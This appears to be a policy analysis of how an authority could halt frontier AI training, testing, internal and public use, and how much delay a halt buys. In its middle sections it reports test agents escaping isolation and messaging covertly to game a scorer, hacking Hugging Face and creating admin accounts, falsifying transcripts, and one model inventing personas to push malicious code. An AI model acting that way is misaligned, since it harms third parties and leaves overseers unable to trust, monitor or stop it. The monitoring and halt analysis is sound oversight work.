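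No compute threshold catches every harmful change. Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). The allowance should therefore exclude any training meant to weaken safeguards. It should also exclude training that gives the model tools or network access, the kind of work OpenAI restricted most heavily.

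The safety exemption will cause the most arguments. OpenAI put safety and alignment workloads first in August, but its post contains no test for what qualifies. Some of the techniques it lists could serve safety or capabilities. A better reward model, for example, is a grader that is harder to fool, so it discourages cheating and also makes reinforcement learning more effective at teaching useful skills. The exemption should therefore depend on what happens to the model's measured abilities and to the new weights, whatever the researchers call their project.

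### How broad should the ban be?

A total ban on post-training the named model would be simpler. Inspectors would not have to judge anybody's motives or add up compute from dozens of small runs, and the developer could not disguise a capability run as safety research. OpenAI's experience also supports a broad ban. The company restarted work selectively in August, under safeguards it chose itself, and a model escaped in September.

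But a total ban would also stop training meant to fix safety problems. If the model is already in use, people will keep finding ways around its safeguards, and the developer may need to train it further to block them. Researchers also need to train models to learn why reinforcement learning produces bad behavior and to test proposed remedies. After the September escape, OpenAI planned more training, with better alignment.

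A ban might also push work elsewhere. A developer with idle chips could use them to pretrain a bigger model, unless the order also covered pretraining. Its researchers could keep improving their methods with small models and apply all the improvements at once when the ban ended. The resulting jump in capability might be harder to manage than several smaller ones. Competitors would also gain ground, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight base model could keep training it. Pachocki told reporters in August that developers should start building tools to coordinate pauses across companies and countries, according to Forlini.

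A ban on the smallest post-training runs would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors have a fair chance of noticing 100,000 chips running reinforcement learning, but a run on 64 chips looks like any other small job, so the ban would mainly restrict developers who already intended to obey it.

A total ban makes sense for the first days, while the authority finds out what is running and whether anything has escaped. After that, the authority should keep the ban on large reinforcement learning runs and on all training with tools, and allow small runs and safety work under the conditions above. If the developer hides a run or exceeds the allowance, the authority can reimpose the total ban.

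## Extending the halt to testing, internal use and public service

A developer that obeys a ban on further training can still test the models it already has, use them for its own work and sell access to them. Two serious incidents in July 2026 happened during tests of models that had finished pretraining.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It left out many of the safeguards its products have, to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model kept for internal use did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, played a smaller part.

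Each agent (a copy of a model working through a task with tools) had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Stuck agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Their main aim was to learn how the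 test was scored so they could fool the scoring software. They had misjudged how the software worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The numbers of agents are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe those AI agents as often unreliable.

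Halting a pretraining run at one campus would have changed almost nothing in this case, because the models already existed and OpenAI had moved on to reinforcement learning and testing. If an order had ended only the pretraining job, the testers could have carried on with more free chips than before. Cutting the campus's power would have stopped the test if it was running there, but OpenAI could then have restarted it elsewhere.

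A halt on reinforcement learning in late May might have prevented the attack. By then an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later found that agents had communicated without authorization and tried to probe their surroundings more often over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI's least disruptive chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced it to an earlier round of the same test, in which agents were already using OpenAI's systems to pass messages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports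 that the alert was one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Stopping that one test would have meant losing some scores that OpenAI could have collected later.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident at the end of the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

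Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, about one in five. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

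AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases only an alert human prevented it. AISI's own choices also contributed to what the agent did. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so the one-in-five figure is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere.

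Halting Anthropic's pretraining would have been even less relevant here than in OpenAI's case. Mythos 5 was a finished model, and the agents worked from AISI's own systems, in a different country from Anthropic's headquarters. Even an order to stop all testing inside Anthropic would not have stopped them. AISI could stop the agents by ending the runs. A developer can also cut a tester's API connection, but it first has to learn that something is wrong.

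AISI learned of the agents' misconduct on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. AISI responded quickly, but the misconduct had begun on July 25. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and has since started to introduce some.

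An order to halt testing has to cover contractors and government testers by name, because outside testers are a common weak point. Anthropic found four other incidents in cybersecurity tests, all of them in tests built by one outside partner. In each, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

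### How to stop a model from running

Inference is easier to stop than training in one way, because there is no checkpoint to save and a server stops producing text as soon as someone ends the program. Finding every program that uses the model and cleaning up what the model's agents have left behind is harder.

OpenAI's first step after the break-in, the pause on tool-using inference in its research clusters, made sense. A model without tools can still write text, but it cannot act on what it writes, and nobody has to know which model or task is at fault before taking the tools away. Tracking down the responsible model took longer. OpenAI gives these dates:

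| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Received a security alert and began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | Blocked the test from running at all and, at first, cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment |
| July 23 | Staff reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference of the research model and of models derived from it |
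| July 29 | Found one more checkpoint from the same family still in use, and shut it down |

The work took ten days from the first alert to the last known copy, even though OpenAI owned the model, controlled the machines and badly wanted to stop it. An outside authority would have none of those advantages. The last checkpoint went unnoticed because it had little traffic, which is a good reason to complete an inventory of the weights before an emergency.

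Some of the damage also outlasted the agents that caused it. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's network and used it to regain administrator access. Halting only the first model would not have prevented this. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuild the compromised systems. Whoever stops a group of agents should therefore assume that a second model could continue where the first one stopped, and keep the tools switched off until the cleanup is finished.

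The cleanup must not destroy the agents' transcripts, because investigators have few other ways to find out what happened. The transcripts are still imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those they examined.

OpenAI was restoring workloads case by case and had not finished by August 18, a month after the alert. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

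### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, which reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the staff on call saw no need to stop the run, so it continued. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was a mistake to continue the run, and their investigation had just shown that it was not.

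The rule is slower than it sounds, because there are two periods of 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within half an hour after its monitoring picks up something worrying, and the staff then have another half-hour to clear it. An activity could therefore run for an hour before anyone has to pause it. At 50 tokens a second, 1,200 agents would produce

1,200 × 50 × 3,600 = 216 million tokens

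in that hour, more text than a thousand novels.

An hour would probably have been fast enough in July if the monitoring had been running. OpenAI had such monitors for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI is assessing its own system, and it improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

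A faster attack would need a faster response, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down automatically. The failed automatic shutdown in September shows why such a mechanism needs regular testing. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An authority should have the names of both people in advance.

Monitoring depends on inference. OpenAI's system begins with simple detectors and passes suspicious cases to AI investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts when it searched for further incidents. An order that stops every model in the company also stops these monitors and investigations. That does little harm while nothing else is running, but the monitors have to restart before any other work does. The order could let the developer use one older,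 named model for monitoring and investigation, without access to outside networks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the break-in, the US government had shown how quickly it could end a public service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and had disabled both models by the end of that day (Fortune, 2026).

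Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as an export control that barred every foreign national from using the two models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order did not tell Anthropic to withdraw any model, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to the two models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

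Export controls normally restrict the transfer of goods and technology. They can also apply to people inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that later lifted the restriction, which explicitly mentions deemed exports. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that applying these rules to the mere use of a model was unprecedented. Tech Policy Press points out that when a model runs on American servers, the weights stay in the country and only access to them crosses the border.

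As Anthropic described it, the order did not prevent its American employees from using the models. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether they did. Some internal use almost certainly continued, because over the next two weeks the company developed a new filter for Fable 5 and measured how well it worked. The order also did not restrict further training by American staff.

On June 26, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow as soon as possible.

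Much of the harm fell on customers, who lost a product that many had only just begun to use, with no notice and no date for its return. Foreign employees of Anthropic lost access to their own company's best models. Security experts complained in an open letter, cited by the digital rights group EFF, that the order kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that American companies could also suffer in the longer term, since foreign buyers might conclude that they should not depend on American AI. The models have since returned, but their new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

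It is less clear how much danger the withdrawal removed. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to reduce the danger described in the Amazon report. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials could reasonably worry about the next bypass, since the company itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats all its safeguards.

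EFF's objection that the order left out comparable models from other developers is more serious for anyone planning a halt. A customer who loses one model can switch to a rival's within minutes, so withdrawing a model removes a danger only to the extent that it can do something dangerous that other models can't.

### Why a service survives the loss of one site

The June order worked because it applied to the company. Closing a single data center would have affected the service far less, because each site has its own copy of the weights. When a site fails, the answers in progress there are lost, but the software that distributes requests sends new requests to the remaining sites.

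Those sites then need enough spare capacity. If n equal sites normally run at a share u of their capacity and one of them closes, the load on each of the others becomes

new load = u × n ÷ (n − 1)

At a normal load of 70 percent:

| Sites before the closure | Load on each remaining site |
|---|---|
| 3 | 105% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 78% |

If the developer had five or ten sites, most customers would notice little. If it had three, it would be about 5 percent short. It could then set tighter limits for free users, take chips from internal work or send some requests to a smaller model. Anthropic can already do the last of these, since requests that Fable 5's filters block go to Opus 4.8.

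Customers can also reach the same model through cloud companies that sell it, and the sites may be in different countries. OpenAI lets customers have requests processed in the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, according to tbreak, a regional technology website, and the Emirati service continued through the August training pause. An authority would need several governments to cooperate to end such a service site by site.

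Faults in shared software can disrupt these services far more easily. On July 9, 2025, OpenAI engineers made a faulty change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also controlled some customer services. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* records about 20 minutes of problems with one model and about 35 minutes of errors in ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI explained that in another incident, a safety mechanism paused the software that assigns chips to models. When the pause ended, a backlog of outdated changes took effect all at once and disabled servers for many models for about 30 minutes.

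Both times, the data centers were intact and the failures came from the systems that coordinate them. An authority can make use of this because the developer's own controls can switch a model off at every site the developer manages, while an inspector at one power line can switch off only one site. The cloud companies may have to act separately where they run the model themselves.

In some cases, closing one site could still interrupt service. A new or very sensitive model may run on only one or two clusters, so closing the right one could stop it. A customer whose contract requires processing in a particular region may lose the service if the developer has just one site there. If the login system or customer database depends on a single site, closing that site could leave the model running but prevent customers from reaching it. Developers try to remove such weaknesses, and OpenAI planned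 regular disaster recovery drills after a different fault.

### Internal use for AI research

Withdrawing a model from the public does not stop the developer from using it internally. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 came from internal use. The research model behind most of the attack had never been on sale, so an order against OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

Internal use also tends to involve fewer safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during the same kind of test. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that a model can behave very differently inside the company than it does in the public product, though it doesn't show that the public product is a hundred times safer in general. An internal agent may also have access to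 training code, other models' weights and the company's network.

A public withdrawal can even increase internal use. Suppose the hypothetical trillion-parameter model occupies 5,000 of the eight-chip Blackwell servers when an authority orders the developer to withdraw it. Those servers can run

5,000 × 40 = 200,000 instances

at once. With no customers to serve, the developer can give them all to its researchers, to write training code, run experiments or generate data for the next model. The public is then safe from misuse of the current model, while the developer makes faster progress on a more capable one. If the authority was worried about automated AI research, its order has made things worse.

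Anthropic has at least partly limited both kinds of use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and introduced the 14-day wait on using new models for capabilities research.

Both measures allow a lot of activity to continue. A pause in general release still allows access for selected partners. The wait applies to new models, so those already in use can keep speeding up research. It also covers only research meant to make models more capable, a category that is hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix slow training code may call it maintenance, but the fix will make the next model train faster. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts, and describes the wait as an experiment.

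An authority would do better to limit internal use by quantity and access than by purpose. It could let the developer run the model on 100 servers, enough for 4,000 instances, and bar those instances from accessing training code, training data or the clusters used to build the next model. An inspector can count servers and read access records without judging a researcher's intent. These limits would also slow some useful work, including safety research that needs many experiments, but the authority could allow more servers for a specific project.

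Cyberdefense is the hardest use to restrict. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending its systems against other models. If an order takes a company's best model away from its security team, attackers with a rival or stolen model may break in more easily, and their targets would include the weights that the authority wanted to contain. The security team could keep using the model under the same server limit, with every session logged. But the team would still be running a dangerous model with access to the company's most sensitive systems, so the authority should allow this only if an older model cannot do the job.

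## Estimating how much time a halt buys

An authority that orders a halt will want to know how much it delays the danger, which may be less than the length of the halt. If a run stops for 42 days, its model may appear 42 days late, but the dangerous ability that worried the authority could arrive a month late, three days late or on time, because the developer can keep making progress in other ways.

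### Why the delay is usually shorter than the halt

Developers learn how to build their next model largely from experiments, such as small training runs that compare methods or mixtures of data. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work of this kind, and only a minority to the final training runs of the models it released. That estimate is old, and reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since. Developers don't routinely publish newer figures, though *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that they should. If the 2024 split still roughly holds, stopping the largest run would leave most of the research going.

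Stopping only the job may even free up more chips for that research. In 42 days, the hypothetical campus's 100,000 H100s could run eight of the five-day reinforcement learning stages from the earlier example, or a very large number of experiments. Cutting power to the campus prevents this there, but not at other sites.

Other work needs few chips. During a halt, engineers can clean data, build training tasks and fix code with help from AI agents. That help is already important. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated late in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI was much of the reason.

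A run that starts later also starts with better methods. Suppose that each year, new methods divide the compute needed for a given result by g. A run that starts d days late then takes

planned length ÷ g^(d ÷ 365)

If g is 3, delaying the 70-day run by 42 days shortens it to about 62 days, so the model arrives 34 days late instead of 42. If g is 10, the run takes 54 days and the model arrives 26 days late. Both values of g are assumptions, but progress has been quick. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's measurements that its base models' loss on predicting the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, six weeks bring about as much improvement as ten months did before. Some of that improvement probably comes from bigger runs rather than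 better methods, so it doesn't translate directly into a value for g.

A run stopped halfway benefits less from better methods, because its checkpoint ties it to the model's original design. The developer can improve the data for the second half, but not much else. If the halt lasts long enough, though, starting over becomes quicker than finishing the old run. For a run with half its work left, that happens once methods have become twice as efficient, which takes about 230 days if g is 3 and 110 days if g is 10. After that, sealing the old checkpoints no longer delays the developer.

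### When the delay could exceed the halt

The finished model might have sped up later research, in which case the halt costs more than the model itself. Suppose it would have made research m times as fast. During a halt of d days, research continues at the old speed, and the faster research starts d days late. The delay to whatever that research eventually produces is

d × (1 − 1 ÷ m)

A 42-day halt delays the developer by 21 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and by about 34 days if it makes research five times as fast. The delay is always less than 42 days, however useful the model is, because the developer keeps everything it had before the halt and produces some new results during it.

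The delay can exceed the halt if the developer misses a fixed date. Suppose the model would have found a better training method just in time for a huge run on a new campus. After a six-week halt, the method isn't ready when the campus opens, and the developer starts the run with the old method rather than leave the campus idle. If the next run of that size is six months away, the halt has delayed the better method's use at that scale by six months.

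The same can happen if the halt makes the developer lose something it cannot quickly replace. Its best engineers may leave, or the owner of the campus may rent the chips to somebody else. If the authority deletes the checkpoints of a half-finished run, the developer also has to repeat up to 35 days of training. The authority can't predict these losses well enough to count on them, except for the one from deletion.

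### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Two estimates of how much six weeks are worth differ widely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement, which calls the delay "very substantial" because the top American developers usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

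*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic may also extend the delay if it needs more time. Besides giving up time on its chips, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment projects, according to Rojas.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much smaller estimate. In its model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

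Two or three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the forecast implies that about 94 percent of Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities continues while the pretraining run is halted.

The calculation assumes that the halt stops one pretraining run and leaves the rest of the company's research and development going. The underlying model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the methods, so better methods found during the delay count just as more chips would. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach particular milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes an early milestone, the full automation of coding, and a much later one, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

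The forecasters now prefer to date the coding milestone using uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how long uplift minus one takes to double, and extends that trend. For instance, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, uplift minus one is 0.5. Three doublings bring it to 4, when engineers would work five times as fast. The forecast therefore depends on the trend continuing and on research speeding up as AI improves. Someone who expects progress to depend mainly on ever larger pretraining runs should expect a halt to cause a delay longer than two or three days.

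Nobody has checked the model against a real halt, and two to three days is too precise to take literally. Still, the two estimates are compatible. Amodei is talking about Anthropic's place in a race, where releasing a model six weeks late can lose the company customers and influence. Lifland's is the kind of estimate an authority needs. It concerns when AI becomes dangerous, which depends much less on the date of one pretraining run.

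The estimate also depends on what the developer would have done without the halt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. No public information settles this. If so, even an estimate of two or three days' delay is too high.

### Waiting periods and a cap on research compute

A restriction on research can buy more time than a longer halt on training. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, described earlier, applies to each model that advances the frontier. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The period, which a regulator could lengthen, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement.

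Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table combines their estimates for superintelligence with Larsen and Dean's for a compute cap and Lifland's for everything else. The estimates refer to different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
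|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
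| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Capabilities research limited to 15 percent of compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are medians of very wide ranges. They generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock's results fit well with Lifland's, but both come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

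The wait before researchers can use each new model delays later milestones by more than its own length, because it recurs with every model and slows research more as AI progress speeds up. Suppose better models double the speed of research every 180 days. Researchers who have to use a model 14 days old then work at 2^(−14 ÷ 180), or 95 percent, of full speed. If the doubling time falls to 30 days, the same wait reduces them to 72 percent.

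Adding up the waits overestimates the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock get 37 days, less than half of that, because they assume that researchers keep working during the waits with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

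Waiting periods also avoid a drawback of stopping training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company could use a checkpoint only for safety tests until a fixed number of days after registering it, but could keep training it during that time. If the rule also blocked the next stage of training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also build up unused improvements to their methods, as they might under a total ban on post-training. Once training resumes, this stock of improvements, known as an overhang, offsets some of the time gained by the halt.

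The cap on capabilities research is more drastic. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research as anything that helps make models more capable, including experiments, data preparation, training and the internal use of AI for any of these. A company with the made-up division of compute above would have to cut that work by about three-quarters, from 64 percent of its compute to 15. It could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research, whereas a power cut would leave them idle. The cap also builds up an overhang, because the company can switch the chips back to capabilities research when the cap ends.

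Larsen and Dean call the one-year figure a rough estimate and assume the cap begins in January 2027. Amodei had argued earlier in the autumn that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the cap comes close to a delay of that length. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put longer-lasting controls in place.

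### A limit on perplexity

Another option is to halt training when a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a choice between about two tokens.

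Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement, which Cotra and Denain put at 0.156 a year, models would pass through the 0.68 to 0.7 range in about seven weeks, so the companies would have to agree quickly.

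Davidmanheim points out that loss per token is difficult to compare across companies because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If the passage is 1,300 tokens for one model and 1,800 for the other, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.51, and the second model appears far past the limit. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would largely solve this.

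Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur. An auditor would catch that trick easily but might miss subtler ones, such as training data that makes the model's predictions look worse than they are.

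Two further objections concern more directly how much time a limit buys. An overhang would build up under a limit too, and companies could use it to catch up quickly when the limit ended or one of them broke it. Existing base models may also already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into an AI that automates AI research. Such an AI could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

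Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer other measures. They argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They also argue that an authority can reduce the overhang by lifting the limit gradually. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods.

### Rivals who do not halt

Halting one developer can delay a danger only until another developer builds a model that poses the same danger. By Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers, halting only the leading American company would delay the danger by a few months at most, however long the halt lasts. Halting all the American companies would rarely delay it by more than 6 to 12 months, because Chinese developers would catch up. Halting a company that isn't in the lead may not delay the danger at all, although having fewer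 companies with a dangerous model is of some benefit.

The gaps can also change during a halt. Rivals may hire the halted company's engineers and win over its customers, then use the added revenue to buy more chips. Rivals that depend on distilling the leader's models might slow down instead.

Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the American lead over China. Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and favors slowing down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume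 as slowly as it could without losing.

Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a few extra months are enough, the existing lead may provide them. If it takes years, a halt in one country is mainly useful for what governments can negotiate while it lasts.

### Working out the time bought

An authority can make its own estimate, with the developer's records and some rough guesses. It should begin by naming the dangerous ability, since the same halt can postpone one ability by weeks and another not at all. The rest takes four steps:

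1. **Compute removed.** Work out what share of the developer's research compute the order really takes away. If the developer has 400,000 chips for research and a power cut idles 100,000 of them, the share is 25 percent. Chips that merely switch from the halted run to experiments don't count as removed.

2. **Work that continues.** Estimate how much of the developer's progress stops, and multiply it by the length of the halt. If progress falls in proportion to compute, a 42-day power cut costs 0.25 × 42 = 10.5 days. The cost is lower if the developer drops its least useful experiments first, and higher if the halted run mattered more than its share of the chips suggests. If the order stops only the job, the AI Futures Project's figure of 5 to 7 percent is a reasonable starting point, and gives two to three days.

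3. **Existing models.** Ask whether a finished model already has the ability, in which case the halt buys nothing. If none does, estimate when further post-training could give it to a model whose weights already exist.

4. **The next competitor.** Estimate when the nearest rival outside the order will have the ability.

The danger arrives by whichever route is quickest, so

time bought = earliest date with the halt − earliest date without it

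Suppose the authority arrives at these dates, counted from the day of the order:

| Route to the ability | Without the halt | With a 42-day power cut |
|---|---|---|
| The halted developer's main research | Day 200 | Day 210 |
| Post-training of an existing model | Day 230 | Day 230 |
| The nearest rival | Day 206 | Day 206 |
| Earliest | Day 200 | Day 206 |

The 42-day halt buys six days. Doubling its length would move the developer's own date to about day 221 but still buy only six days, because the rival would get there first. Cutting a quarter of the rival's research compute for 42 days would move the rival's date to about day 216, and combining that cut with the original halt would buy ten days. Much longer halts on both would buy at most 30 days, because by then someone would have finished post-training the existing model.

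All of these dates are guesses, so the authority should repeat the calculation with the earliest and latest dates it finds believable. If the rival might have the ability on day 195, the halt may gain no time. If the rival is unlikely to have it before day 300, a longer halt on the developer is worth more than an order against the rival.

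## Writing the order and checking that it is obeyed

After estimating how much delay a halt would cause, an authority has to decide whether its order should name a site, a model or a developer. Each choice leaves different gaps.

| Order addressed to | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A site | All computing at one campus, or one job there | The same run at other campuses, and copies of the weights elsewhere |
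| A model | Training and use of that model at every site the order reaches | The models it came from, relatives nobody listed, and any new model |
| A developer | Whatever the order forbids, throughout the company | Rivals, thieves, and the companies that own the chips or sell access |

Inspectors can enforce a site order quickly, because they have only one campus to visit and can see whether the machines are running. A model order applies to the weights wherever they go, provided the authority has listed the right files. An order to the developer can cover work that nobody has listed, including models that don't exist yet, but a broad one may also stop customer service and safety research that posed no danger.

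The order should combine the three by binding the developer, naming the models and listing the sites that inspectors will visit. Copies should go to the chip owners and cloud companies.

### Two bills in the US Congress

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a halt. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers the oversight of frontier AI broadly and deals with emergency orders in Section 8. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' much shorter *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

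| Feature | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| When | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending | After an incident |
| What it can stop | Training, internal use and deployment | Inference and user access (no mention of training) |
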